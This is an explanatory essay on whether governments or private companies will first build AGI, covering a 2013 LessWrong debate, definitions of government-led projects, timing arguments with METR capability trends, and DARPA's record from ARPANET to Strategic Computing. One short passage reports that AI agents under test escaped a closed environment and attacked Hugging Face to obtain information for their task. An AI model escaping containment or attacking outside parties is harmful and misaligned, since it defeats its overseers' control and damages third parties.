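# Will governments or companies be first to build artificial general intelligence? The record of government software and research agencies

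## What "first developer" means and where the question comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, from writing software to running a research programme. People who study AI policy disagree about whether a government or a private company will build it first. The answer matters because the first developer decides when to train such a system and what to do with it. They disagree partly because the evidence is mixed, since states paid for much of early computing but also bought a lot of software that never worked. They also disagree because "government", "first" and "build" can each mean several things.

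An early debate on the question took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. On 5 December 2013, Brian Tomasik of the Foundational Research Institute, a small group concerned with preventing large-scale future suffering, wrote *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* and posted it there. He thought there was a decent chance that governments would build artificial general intelligence first. He reasoned that advanced AI threatens national security, so a competent military would not let private research continue indefinitely. He expected that the US military would at some point confiscate the project from a company such as Google, unless the military was already secretly ahead.

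One reader asked in reply, "Have governments historically been good at developing innovative software?" The reader had last heard that governments were having trouble with CRUD websites, simple sites that only create, read, update and delete records. This was probably a reference to HealthCare.gov, the US health-insurance site, which had failed at its launch two months earlier. The reader added that it would be fairer to look at the record of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, originally called ARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon.

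People replied that ARPA had invented the internet, that DARPA was funding the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects American ones, had been ahead of everyone else in cryptography and possibly still was. Another reply was that few people would call governments failures at building nuclear arsenals or remote weapons-control systems. A sceptic answered that there was no market to compare weapons with, and suggested comparing government space programmes with private spaceflight instead.

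The thread then turned to hiring and to government bans. One participant argued that governments are rich enough to employ the smartest people. Another guessed that most top engineers would rather earn $150,000 at Google than $200,000 from the government, because above a certain salary they care more about the work and their colleagues. The reply was that governments could get around this by using contractors. The defender of governments also conceded that companies sometimes produce technology more cheaply, but expected states to prohibit private work on anything as dangerous as AGI. Companies might still move too fast for the ban to stop them, the same participant acknowledged. Someone objected that a state has to recognize the danger before it can ban anything.

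The forum post had no reply to the software question, but Tomasik revised the essay until February 2016, and the later version includes one. Tomasik grants that the US government as a whole is slow and fairly incompetent with computer technology, but holds that some branches, including the NSA and DARPA, work at the cutting edge. Tomasik also cites the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the computer network that ARPA paid for, as signs of what the government can do "when it really tries". Distinguishing between branches improves the argument, but the list still treats a bomb project, a space programme and a research network as comparable, though the government played a different part in each.

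### Where the finishing line is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a study built around a forecasting workshop, required a definition of advanced AI that a panel of judges could apply. It describes some existing definitions as too vague, some as covering only military or only economic effects, and some as possibly fitting a system that changed little in the world. The study instead uses a threshold called AIR-10, which is met when an AI system speeds up leading AI teams' search for better algorithms and new model architectures tenfold. Faster engineering of large training runs and faster chip design do not count.

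In principle, a trial could decide whether a system qualifies. Organizers would randomly assign research teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 or for one week with the candidate system. Judges would then rate the results without knowing which teams had used the system. If the one-week teams' work is as good as the ten-week teams', the system has reached AIR-10. According to the study, nobody may ever run such a trial. Experts who know the system would then have to judge by comparing how fast teams worked before and after they got it.

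Some writers use "AGI" to mean something very close to AIR-10, which is much narrower than the full range of human intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described AGI in 2024 as a system that could compress ten years of human progress on algorithms into less than one year. The term can therefore mean a machine that does nearly every intellectual job or one that is extraordinarily good at a single job.

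The choice of threshold can change who counts as first. Suppose a company's model reaches AIR-10 in March. It finds better training algorithms ten times faster than people did alone, but it cannot yet be trusted with a court case or a hospital budget. In June the government, alarmed, merges the country's main AI laboratories into a single project that it controls, and eighteen months later that project completes a system that can do nearly all intellectual work. The company was then first to reach AIR-10, although the government was first to build AGI in the broad sense. The study treats it as plausible that AI systems could do nearly all remote work within a few years of automating AI research, so a gap of that length is not far-fetched. A state would also have less time to step in before an early threshold, which the public might hardly notice, so a forecast about AIR-10 should lean further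 towards companies than a forecast about AGI in the broad sense.

### What a government has to do to count as the developer

In everyday talk, "the government developed it" can describe any of five roles. A state can pay for research that other people carry out and own. It can build the system with its own staff, or hire a company to build it. It can take over a company, or one of a company's projects, during development. Or it can stay out of development and get involved only at the end, as a regulator or a customer.

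Boston Dynamics, one of the forum's own examples, shows that a government can fund a technology while a private company owns the firm that makes it. DARPA had paid for several of the firm's machines, including BigDog, a four-legged load carrier. Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013, the month of Tomasik's post, according to Robohub's *DARPA's Gill Pratt on Google's robotics investments* (2014). Engadget's *What you need to know about DARPA, the Pentagon's mad science division* (2014) reports that Google promised to honour the existing military contracts but made clear that it would not seek government funding.

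*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* sets a stricter standard. It counts a project as government-led only if the government both decides whether and when work on the model starts and stops, and obtains the finished model to deploy as it sees fit. It requires both because AI can do harm during development as well as after release. The definition concerns the United States, but both conditions apply equally well to China or the European Union.

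The study applies this standard to two hypothetical cases. In the first, the White House receives daily reports on a leading company's training run, and the president can halt it over safety or security concerns but never does. The company trains and releases its system. This project is not government-led, because the government never acquires the model. In the second, the government plays no part in training, but a law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with certain militarily important abilities. This project is not government-led either, because the government had no control over the model's development. A project that gave the government both the power to halt training and a copy of the model could qualify.

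Under this standard, official authority over starting and stopping a project is enough for government control. The government need not choose the training data or any technical setting, and the company may keep its own copy of the system. A project could therefore count as government-led even if no public employee ever worked on the system. But a state that seized an AIR-10 system the day after its completion would not count as the developer, however completely it controlled the system from then on. Funding alone is not enough either, because a funder can withdraw its money but cannot stop a company that has other money from continuing.

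The study divides government-led projects into five forms that do not overlap. It defines a project as lasting from the start of the training run until the system reaches the threshold.

| Form | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | Two or more laboratories, public or private, in one project that the government coordinates |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory, from beginning to end |
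| Nationalization | One private laboratory begins the project, and one government laboratory takes it over and completes it |
| Private contractor | One private laboratory, from beginning to end, under a contract it accepted willingly |
| Legal compulsion | One private laboratory, from beginning to end, because the government used the law to make it do the work |

A laboratory is a government laboratory if an agency owns most of it, or if officials make up most of its management or board. The Naval Research Laboratory qualifies because the US Navy owns and runs it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, also qualifies because the Department of Energy owns it, although a private partner operates it.

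Whether a project counts as contract or compulsion depends on how the company came to sign. Under the Defense Production Act, a US law for steering industry towards national defence, the president can order companies to put government contracts ahead of other work. If a company signed freely and the government later used the act to prioritise its contract, the project still belongs under "private contractor". If the government legally forced the company to accept the contract, the project counts as legal compulsion. A project still counts as a contract if the company signed under heavy pressure but without a legal order.

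"Nationalization" is narrower here than in ordinary speech. It can mean the transfer of a whole company, of the project team and its resources, or of only the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. But if the state seized two companies and had them work on one project, that would count as a consortium. If it seized one company a month before the training run began, the whole project would take place in a government laboratory and would count as a government laboratory project. The confiscation that Tomasik predicted could therefore fall under three of the five forms, or under none if it happened after the system was finished. His conclusion was looser than his opening claim. He thought it reasonably likely that governments would end up controlling AI development "or at least partner closely with Google", and a close partnership might meet neither condition.

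### Three kinds of public body

The forum's examples also came from public bodies that do different kinds of work. A research agency such as DARPA pays outside laboratories and companies to attempt ambitious projects, and seldom builds products itself. The encyclopedia article *DARPA* gives it 220 employees and a budget of $4.122 billion for the 2024 financial year. That is nearly $19 million per employee, which only makes sense if the agency spends its money on other people's work. GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator, interviewed Allan Steinhardt, a former DARPA programme manager and chief scientist, about how the agency funds research and chooses projects. DARPA's successes are evidence that it judges people and problems well.

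A mission agency with its own engineers builds things for use in its own work. The NSA, for example, employs mathematicians and programmers to break codes and protect networks. Its record is the best evidence on whether a state can keep first-rate technical people on its payroll, but it is also the hardest to check because secrecy hides both successes and failures.

The trouble with websites arises in a third setting, the department that buys software to run a benefit or a tax. Its officials write down what they want, invite bids and supervise the winning contractor, often with few colleagues who could have written the program themselves. Its record measures procurement, the rules and process by which a government buys from outside suppliers.

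Most quarrels about "the government's record" come from switching between these bodies without saying so. The reader who complained about websites had purchasing departments in mind, while the people who answered with ARPA and the NSA were talking about a research agency and a mission agency, so both sides could be right. *Examples of governments doing good in house or contracted*, a later LessWrong post, also mixes these bodies. It lists DARPA, as a grant maker with an extremely good record, alongside the nuclear weapons laboratories and the cyber work of intelligence agencies. It also ranks the US and the UK two levels above private groups in offensive hacking, which it presents as a personal impression.

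The distinction also affects how relevant each record is to AGI. A project inside a government laboratory would depend on the skills of a mission agency, above all hiring and keeping researchers. A project under contract would depend on the government's ability to specify and supervise work it could not do itself, which purchasing departments have struggled to do. DARPA's record, which people cite most readily, is less directly relevant. It suggests that a state can pick good builders, which would help with a contract or a consortium, but a state that only funds them is not the developer.

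As of December 2026, private companies make the leading models. The strongest publicly available ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. No government laboratory is known to have its own model at that level. To be first by the two-part standard, a state would have to overtake these companies with its own project, or gain both control of a company's project and a right to the finished model before the system reaches the threshold.

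## Arguments that a government or a company would get there first

The debate centers on seven arguments, three for governments and four for companies. Most predate today's language models, and some support a narrower conclusion than their proponents draw. For instance, an argument that a state would seize AGI gives no reason to think the state could build it.

### National security, money and public science

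In his security argument, Tomasik assumed that states do not leave dangerous technologies in private hands. If so, a state will either build AGI itself or seize it from the company about to build it. Tomasik listed three ways private developers might avoid state control: AI could advance so suddenly that no government saw it coming, the developers could stay hidden, or they could move to a country that would protect them. The leading companies are now too large and well known to hide or to move abroad unnoticed, so only a sudden advance could still keep AGI in private hands.

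Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for a government project in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would be so powerful in war that a lead of a few months could be decisive. He also argued that private companies could not stop Chinese spies from copying their models, and that the US government would not let a chief executive control such a weapon. He expected the government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

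Critics answered that electricity was also decisive in war but never had a Manhattan Project. Every tank and missile depends on electricity at some stage, yet private firms largely developed and spread it, and armies became customers. Steel and computing developed in much the same way. On this view, states monopolize finished weapons and buy the rest, since a military can leave most of a supply chain open and guard only the last few steps, such as the blueprints of a bomber.

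The disagreement depends on how much a military would have to add to a general AI model to make it useful in war. A state can buy the model and guard the additions if they involve secret data, special tools and months of adaptation, but a model that can already plan operations or break into networks is close to a weapon. Defenders of the nuclear comparison add that AI, unlike electricity, has a bottleneck, because training a leading model requires a very large computing cluster, much as enriching uranium requires a large plant. A thief who copies the finished weights gets the model without needing the cluster to train it.

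Recent events favour the defenders on the first point. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task. The agents had not been adapted for military use.

The security argument also gives a state a reason not to take over AI development. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. The same fear would discourage a takeover that slowed down the country's best laboratories.

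A simpler argument is that AGI is expensive and states are the richest actors in the world, so a state that tried to build it would outspend its rivals. Tomasik cites Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who wrote that governments, once serious about superhuman AI, would be likely to "out-resource any private company". This argument works only if lack of money is what holds the companies back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that the leading private AI companies had so far raised enough capital from private investors. He expected fewer investors to be able to keep up as costs rose into the hundreds of billions of dollars, though a company can also sell shares to the public. The argument could therefore still prove right, and it gets stronger as AGI gets more expensive.

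A wealthy state also needs its legislature to approve the money. Aschenbrenner argues that Congress can act quickly, citing March 2020, when it went from near-indifference about Covid to appropriating more than a tenth of annual economic output within weeks.

The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, gave another reason to expect public money in research, arguing that companies spend too little on it. A company will pay for research only up to the gain it can keep, and much of the gain from a basic discovery goes to others, because anyone can use an idea once it is public. Companies also avoid work whose results are very uncertain. The state therefore has to pay for research that companies won't fund.

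That is a good argument for public funding of early science, but it does not extend to building a product that customers will pay for. The internet fitted the theory. The state invested first and private capital waited, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* by IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation. Private firms, however, funded today's AI models themselves. IGCC cites a count by Stanford University's AI Index in which nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024 came from industry.

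### How the balance shifts as a technology matures

Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), turned this change of roles into a general model. Leung wrote it while working with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. It covers what Leung calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy and also affect national security. In the model, the state wants growth, military strength and protection from risks, firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research. These goals stay constant, but each actor's money, skill and legal power change over three phases.

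| Phase | State of the technology | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence and promise | Discoveries open up a field, but nobody knows what products will come of it | The state pays for most research, and universities and government laboratories carry it out |
| Commercialization and proliferation | Companies form, private investment grows and armies start to adopt the products | Funding and the ability to innovate move to firms |
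| Consolidation and contestation | A few firms dominate, and an accident or misuse often sets off regulation | Firms lead the technology, while the state makes more use of its power to write rules |

Leung dates the first phase of AI from 1956 to 2012 and the second from 2013. Leung doubts the first two booms in AI research would have happened without early public funding. As the technology matures, the state falls behind because it moves slowly and has less capital for the field than firms do, which is the opposite of what the argument from money predicts.

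In the later phases, the state depends on firms for the best technology, and firms welcome the state as a large customer. But they also come into conflict, because firms want to sell around the world and the state wants to keep the technology from its adversaries. In 2019 Leung predicted that the US government would become both more willing and more able to control AI, with tools such as export controls, and that AI firms would face more pressure to serve national defence.

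If Leung's model is right, a state that enters the field late is unlikely to build AGI itself but has a fairly good chance of imposing its will on the companies that can. Leung tested the model against the American histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and it fitted much of what happened. But Leung also refined the model while studying those cases, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Three technologies from one country are also a small sample, and they provide little evidence about China, where firms have a different relationship with the state.

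### Talent, feedback and contracts

One argument that companies will get there first is that a fairly small number of people determine how fast AI advances, and companies are better at attracting them. These people choose employers by pay, colleagues and purpose, and companies offer them more of what they want. One LessWrong commenter, for example, thought top engineers would take less money to work at Google. On this view, the best people will stay in companies, so companies will keep the lead.

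This is mainly an argument against starting a government laboratory from nothing, because a state that takes over an existing project could get its staff too. Aschenbrenner imagines the core team, a few hundred researchers, moving to a secure site. He also thinks that keeping out spies would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Many of the researchers might refuse to work under these conditions. Leung describes AI researchers as an international community that values open exchange, and expects them to clash with the state as it restricts what they may share. Scientists did join the atomic bomb project under strict secrecy, but many of them feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. For AI researchers to join as willingly today, they would need to find some threat equally convincing.

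Companies also have the advantage that failure drives away customers and investors, which forces them to change course or close, while a public programme can continue for as long as its sponsors defend it. The early history of AI only partly supports this argument, because for most of the 1980s customers kept paying for an approach that did not lead to general AI. According to Leung, sales of expert systems, programs that answered questions from hand-written rules, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to $2 billion in 1988. The systems then proved to be of limited practical use, and several makers of specialized AI hardware collapsed.

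Governments also stopped funding work that was failing. Critical official reviews led to deep cuts in AI funding, in the United States after 1966 and in Britain after 1973. The main difference may be that when a state is almost the only funder, a bad review can shut down a whole field, including the parts that would have worked later, whereas when several companies compete, some can fail while others try something else. That makes competition a better reason than customer feedback to expect a company to be first, though a state could create competition too by funding rival teams.

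A contract to build AGI would have gaps, because nobody can describe AGI in advance as a buyer describes a truck. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed such contracts in 1997, with prisons as their main example. In their model, the manager of a service can both cut costs and improve quality in ways the contract does not cover. A private contractor keeps all the savings, even when the cuts do damage that the contract fails to forbid. But the contractor has to bargain with the government to be paid for improvements, and so gets only part of their value. A public manager has less reason to cut corners, but gets an even smaller share of the value of improvements, because the government can often use them without the manager's help.

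In this model, private provision does better when new ideas matter a great deal and contracts or competition can limit harmful cost-cutting. Public provision does better when cost-cutting would do serious hidden damage and new ideas matter little. Progress towards AGI depends on new ideas, which favours companies. But a buyer would struggle to specify safety in a contract, and a hurried contractor could neglect it, which favours government. The model therefore gives a reason to want public control of AGI, but much less reason to expect a public project to finish first.

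The difficulty with contracts also affects only government projects, because a company that builds AGI with its investors' money does not have to explain to a government what it will deliver. But governments have found ways to manage contractors without describing everything beforehand. Bostrom points to Lockheed Martin and Boeing, which the US government controls closely without owning. The government is the main buyer of their military products, places its own staff in their plants, restricts what they may share with foreigners and can force them to put its orders first. A contract could also meet the two-part standard for a government-led project without describing the model at all.

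### How much time a state would need

The remaining argument for companies is that governments wait until a danger is obvious before acting, and by the time AGI is obviously close, a company may have almost finished it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum essay whose author disclaims expertise in government or law, gives the best reply. It argues that AI has improved fairly steadily, so evidence will build up before AGI arrives, and that national security staff follow such things more closely than elected politicians do. These staff could first visit the leading laboratories and ask to follow their progress. They would probably mention the legal consequences of refusing, since existing laws restrict the export of technology with military uses. Formal control could come later. The visits would not make a project government-led, but they would shorten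 the delay before a takeover.

A simple inequality shows what is at stake. Let *N* be the time a state still needs to notice the danger, *A* the time to authorize a response, *B* the time to build AGI, and *F* the time that the leading company still needs. The state can win by building only if

*N* + *A* + *B* < *F*.

To win by takeover, it has to act before the company finishes, so the condition is only

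*N* + *A* < *F*.

The takeover must also give the state both powers in the two-part standard, and the state's new project must then finish before any company left out of the takeover.

The atomic bomb is one example of how long a government can take to notice a technology and build it. Albert Einstein signed the letter warning President Roosevelt about uranium weapons in August 1939. The US Army set up its bomb project in August 1942 and tested the first bomb in July 1945. The government therefore took about three years to notice and authorize the work, and almost three more to build the bomb. At that pace, a state that had not yet noticed AGI could build it first only if companies were still at least about six years away. It could get there first by taking over a company's work only if companies were at least about three years away.

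Much of the early delay was avoidable. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a government committee to give him just $6,000 for research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee at first ignored its report, and the full-scale effort began only in December. Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted Einstein's letter, blamed the authorities for at least a year's delay.

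Three years is a very long time in AI. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks drawn mostly from software. At that rate the horizon would double ten times in three years, a 1,024-fold increase. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend held, the best models' horizons would reach nearly 28,000 hours, about 14 years of full-time work, before a government moving at the pace of 1939 had authorized anything.

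The same rate of progress limits how much warning a government would get. If officials became alarmed only when AI could do a month of skilled work, they would have about 13 months before it could do a year's worth.

The doubling time looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A change of up to 10 percent in either direction would put three-year growth between about 550-fold and 2,200-fold. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that amounts to only about four months of progress.

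A thousandfold increase is harder to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons was therefore relatively easy to achieve.

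Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the test tasks are too tidy. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that in real work AI can complete only much shorter tasks than in the tests. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If Naam is right, *F* is longer than the chart suggests and states have more time.

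Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that they have less. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027 at somewhat under half, and said he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. AIR-10 is a lower threshold and could come earlier.

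The US government is further along than it was in August 1939, though. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as War on the Rocks notes. Some officials have noticed, so *N* may be close to zero. Suppose that authorization takes nine months, as long as the Americans took to act on the British conclusion, and that the leading company is 18 months from AGI. A government takeover would then come nine months before the company finished. A new government project that took as long as building the bomb did would need 44 months, including authorization, and would finish more than two years after the company.

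A state can also lengthen *F*, which no company can do to a state. Tomasik expected that governments might impose moratoria on private development once they understood the danger. Bostrom mentions a law that would require a licence for advanced AI projects and grant it to one favoured company. Either measure could give a public project more time, but foreign developers would keep working, as the cadets at West Point feared.

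### Where the bomb is a poor guide

The Manhattan Project shows how fast a determined state can build, but it tells us little about whether a state can catch a private leader. The US government was racing against Germany, and no company was trying to sell atomic bombs in 1939. There was also no mass market for bombs. War on the Rocks contrasts the guards and locks around nuclear weapons with an AI industry whose business depends on getting its models to as many users as possible. A government that took over such a business would have to keep supplying millions of customers or cut them off, a choice the army did not face in 1942.

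Secrecy also made the Manhattan Project easier to authorize. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president. Aschenbrenner's version would need trillions of dollars for chips and power, and he accepts that Congress would probably have to be involved. Open debate could add months to *A*. The Covid spending shows that debate doesn't always cause such a delay, but hospitals were about to fill up then, and voters would see nothing comparable in a training run.

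Aschenbrenner thinks the laboratories might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the state. Despite the name he gave it, this would not be much like the Manhattan Project, and he doubts that AI researchers would need to become government employees. He compares the joint venture to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, which built the B-29 bomber in partnership with the military during the Second World War, a project that cost more than the atomic bomb. Such a venture would be a government-led consortium if it met the two-part standard, and otherwise the state would be a very large customer.

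## DARPA's record of funding ambitious computing

The Manhattan Project and the B-29 were wartime efforts. In peacetime, DARPA has funded many of the US government's most ambitious computing projects. The Eisenhower administration set up the agency in 1958, months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. DARPA has paid for AI research since the early 1960s, and between 1983 and 1993 it spent about $1 billion on a programme meant to produce machine intelligence, which was a state's attempt to get something like AGI built. It also funded several technologies that companies later sold to millions of people.

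### How the agency works

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It relies on about a hundred programme managers. Most come from universities, companies or the armed forces and leave within three to five years. A manager proposes a programme, invites outside teams to apply, chooses among them and follows their work closely. Contracts usually run in phases with measurable milestones, so the manager can stop paying a team that falls short and move the money elsewhere. Because terms are short, the agency keeps bringing in people who know the latest research, and managers have little reason to protect a failing project to advance their careers there.

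George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, left it a list of questions that managers still have to answer before they get money. They must explain, without jargon, what they are trying to do, how people do it today and what is new about their approach. They must also set out the risks, the cost and how they will test, midway and at the end, whether the work is succeeding.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) argued that the DARPA model's two defining features are unusual administrative flexibility and programme directors with real authority to design programmes and to select and manage projects. They thought the model suited research with a clear mission on young technologies that existing institutions develop poorly. AI fitted that description well in 1962.

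DARPA's small staff is a little misleading, though. Roland and Shiman (2002) concluded in *Strategic Computing* that the agency stays lean by leaving its bureaucracy to other institutions. They experienced this themselves when DARPA hired them as historians to write about its billion-dollar AI programme. Their contract took eight months to settle, mainly because the two sides disagreed about who would control the findings. Authorization passed from a DARPA office through a contracting officer, a Navy centre and a subcontracting agent to their university. DARPA later withdrew its funding, so they finished the book with no sponsor to please. They never got full access to the agency's records, but theirs is still the most detailed account of the programme.

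### The university laboratories and the ARPANET

The field of AI began with a small amount of private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and Bell Laboratories and IBM supported some of the organizers, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of public support for computing by the National Research Council, which advises the US government. IBM soon lost interest, and around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI. The Air Force and the Navy paid for some of the best early work, but their funding was modest.

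In 1962, ARPA opened an office for computing research under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider wanted computers to work alongside people, and justified AI to the Pentagon as a key to better command and control of its forces. In practice, the office gave researchers great freedom. Project MAC, a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The office also built up AI centres at Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon University), Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie, later said that support on this scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

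DARPA's funding mainly produced trained people and a new academic discipline. Graduates of the laboratories it funded took AI to other universities and into companies. The laboratories' research freedom lasted until about 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. Managers then began asking for interim reports and practical results.

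The same office paid for ARPANET, which began in 1966 with about $1 million and was meant to let researchers at one laboratory use computers at another. The network used packet switching, which cuts a message into small blocks that travel separately and are reassembled at the other end. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had each worked out this method. IBM declined to bid on building the network's switching computers, so a much smaller company, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), built them. The first message went from Los Angeles to SRI in October 1969.

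AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, turned down an offer to take over ARPANET in the early 1970s. DARPA kept it going and paid for the rules Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf designed to let separate networks connect. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds research, then built a larger network for universities, and private companies took over its role as the internet's backbone in 1995. ARPANET meets the two-part standard for a government-led project because the government decided when to build it and controlled the finished network, though a private contractor did the work. It is the best example in DARPA's history of a state being first with an important computing system, in a field that the largest companies didn't want to enter.

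### A speech programme that ended too early

In 1971 DARPA set out to build computers that could understand continuous speech. Lawrence Roberts, then head of the computing office, went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but an advisory board cut this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for another five.

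By 1976 Carnegie Mellon had demonstrated two systems and BBN one. SRI had developed another with a second company, but nobody ever tested it. HARPY, one of the Carnegie Mellon systems, came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. Nobody could say for certain, because DARPA had not fully decided at the start how it would test the systems. Some DARPA managers believed the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the second five years. Licklider thought it had met its main objectives but lacked an impressive device to show for them.

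The idea that eventually succeeded came from two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker. Most of their colleagues were trying to give computers knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker was likely to mean. The Bakers used only statistics. In simplified form, if *A* is the recorded sound, their program looks for the sequence of words *W* that maximizes

*P*(*A* | *W*) × *P*(*W*).

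The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say those words in that order. "Two cups of tea" and "too cups of tee" sound the same, but the second factor is much higher for the first phrase.

The Bakers moved to IBM in 1975, where their program could recognize 1,000 words but took about an hour to decode one sentence. In 1982 they founded their own company, Dragon Systems, which survived partly on government contracts, including a series from DARPA that began in 1986. Dragon launched a successful dictation program for ordinary computers in July 1997, 26 years after DARPA started its speech program, and IBM launched a competitor the next month. By coincidence, the internet also took 26 years to get from the first ARPANET message to private operation.

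The case shows a drawback of being free to cancel projects. A manager can use a milestone to see that a team has missed its target, but not to judge whether the approach will work once computers are a thousand times faster. IBM continued speech research after DARPA cancelled its program. When DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984, it agreed on tests with the researchers in advance and compared their systems every year. Good techniques then spread quickly between groups, though the National Research Council thought this approach may also have narrowed the range of ideas that people tried.

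### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, a plan dated 28 October 1983, proposed a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Kahn, who by then ran the computing office, believed that chips, computer designs and AI software were all ready for rapid progress. If DARPA advanced them together, the result might be machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. President Reagan was raising defence spending, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had alarmed Congress, so Kahn had a good chance of getting the money.

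Kahn drew the programme as a pyramid. Shared services such as chip-making formed the base, followed by microelectronics, computer architecture and AI software, with machine intelligence at the top. He expected advances at the lower levels to support those above, and useful applications to emerge when the technology was ready. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not think that Congress or the armed forces would pay for that. He insisted on specific military products with deadlines, and expected work on them to advance the technology. The plan included both approaches, and nobody settled which would take priority if they conflicted.

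Roland and Shiman put the programme's total cost at $1,000,417,775.68, based on accounts that Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. About 60 percent of the money went to industry. DARPA had been the main public funder of AI since the 1960s and remained so during the programme. According to figures reproduced by the National Research Council, DARPA supplied $187 million of the $274 million that the federal government spent on AI research in 1988, or about two-thirds.

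| Part of the programme | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | A self-driving vehicle for the Army | DARPA cancelled it, but Carnegie Mellon went on developing its own test vehicles |
| Pilot's Associate | A computer assistant for Air Force pilots | Some useful parts, then cancellation |
| Battle management | Planning tools for the Navy | Two expert systems that helped the Navy with planning and analysis |
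| General expert systems | One reasoning program that could serve many fields | Only programs custom-built for single tasks |
| Computer vision | Machines that interpret what they see | No method that worked consistently |
| Speech and language | Machines that understand speech and text | Met or exceeded the 1983 goals |
| Parallel computers | Much faster machines with many processors | Record speeds, but most problems were very hard to program for them |

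Some of these parts were real achievements. By late 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognize 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, at close to normal speed. But the parts were not combined as planned. The general expert system, which was supposed to run on the new parallel computers and guide the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, was never built. DARPA gradually turned to high-performance computing, mainly for scientific calculation, and dropped machine intelligence from its goals.

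DARPA's practice of appointing managers for short terms made this worse. Short terms work well when each manager has a separate project, but this programme needed someone to follow one design for a decade. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had brought in to carry out the plan, all left within months of each other in 1985. DARPA had six directors and one acting director during the programme's ten years, and its managers tried at least eight schemes for coordinating the work. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI software, wanted to make one contractor responsible for combining everyone's results, but he left before the scheme was ready. Another manager, Jack Schwartz, cut funding for AI because the field was making little progress. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 also hurt the programme.

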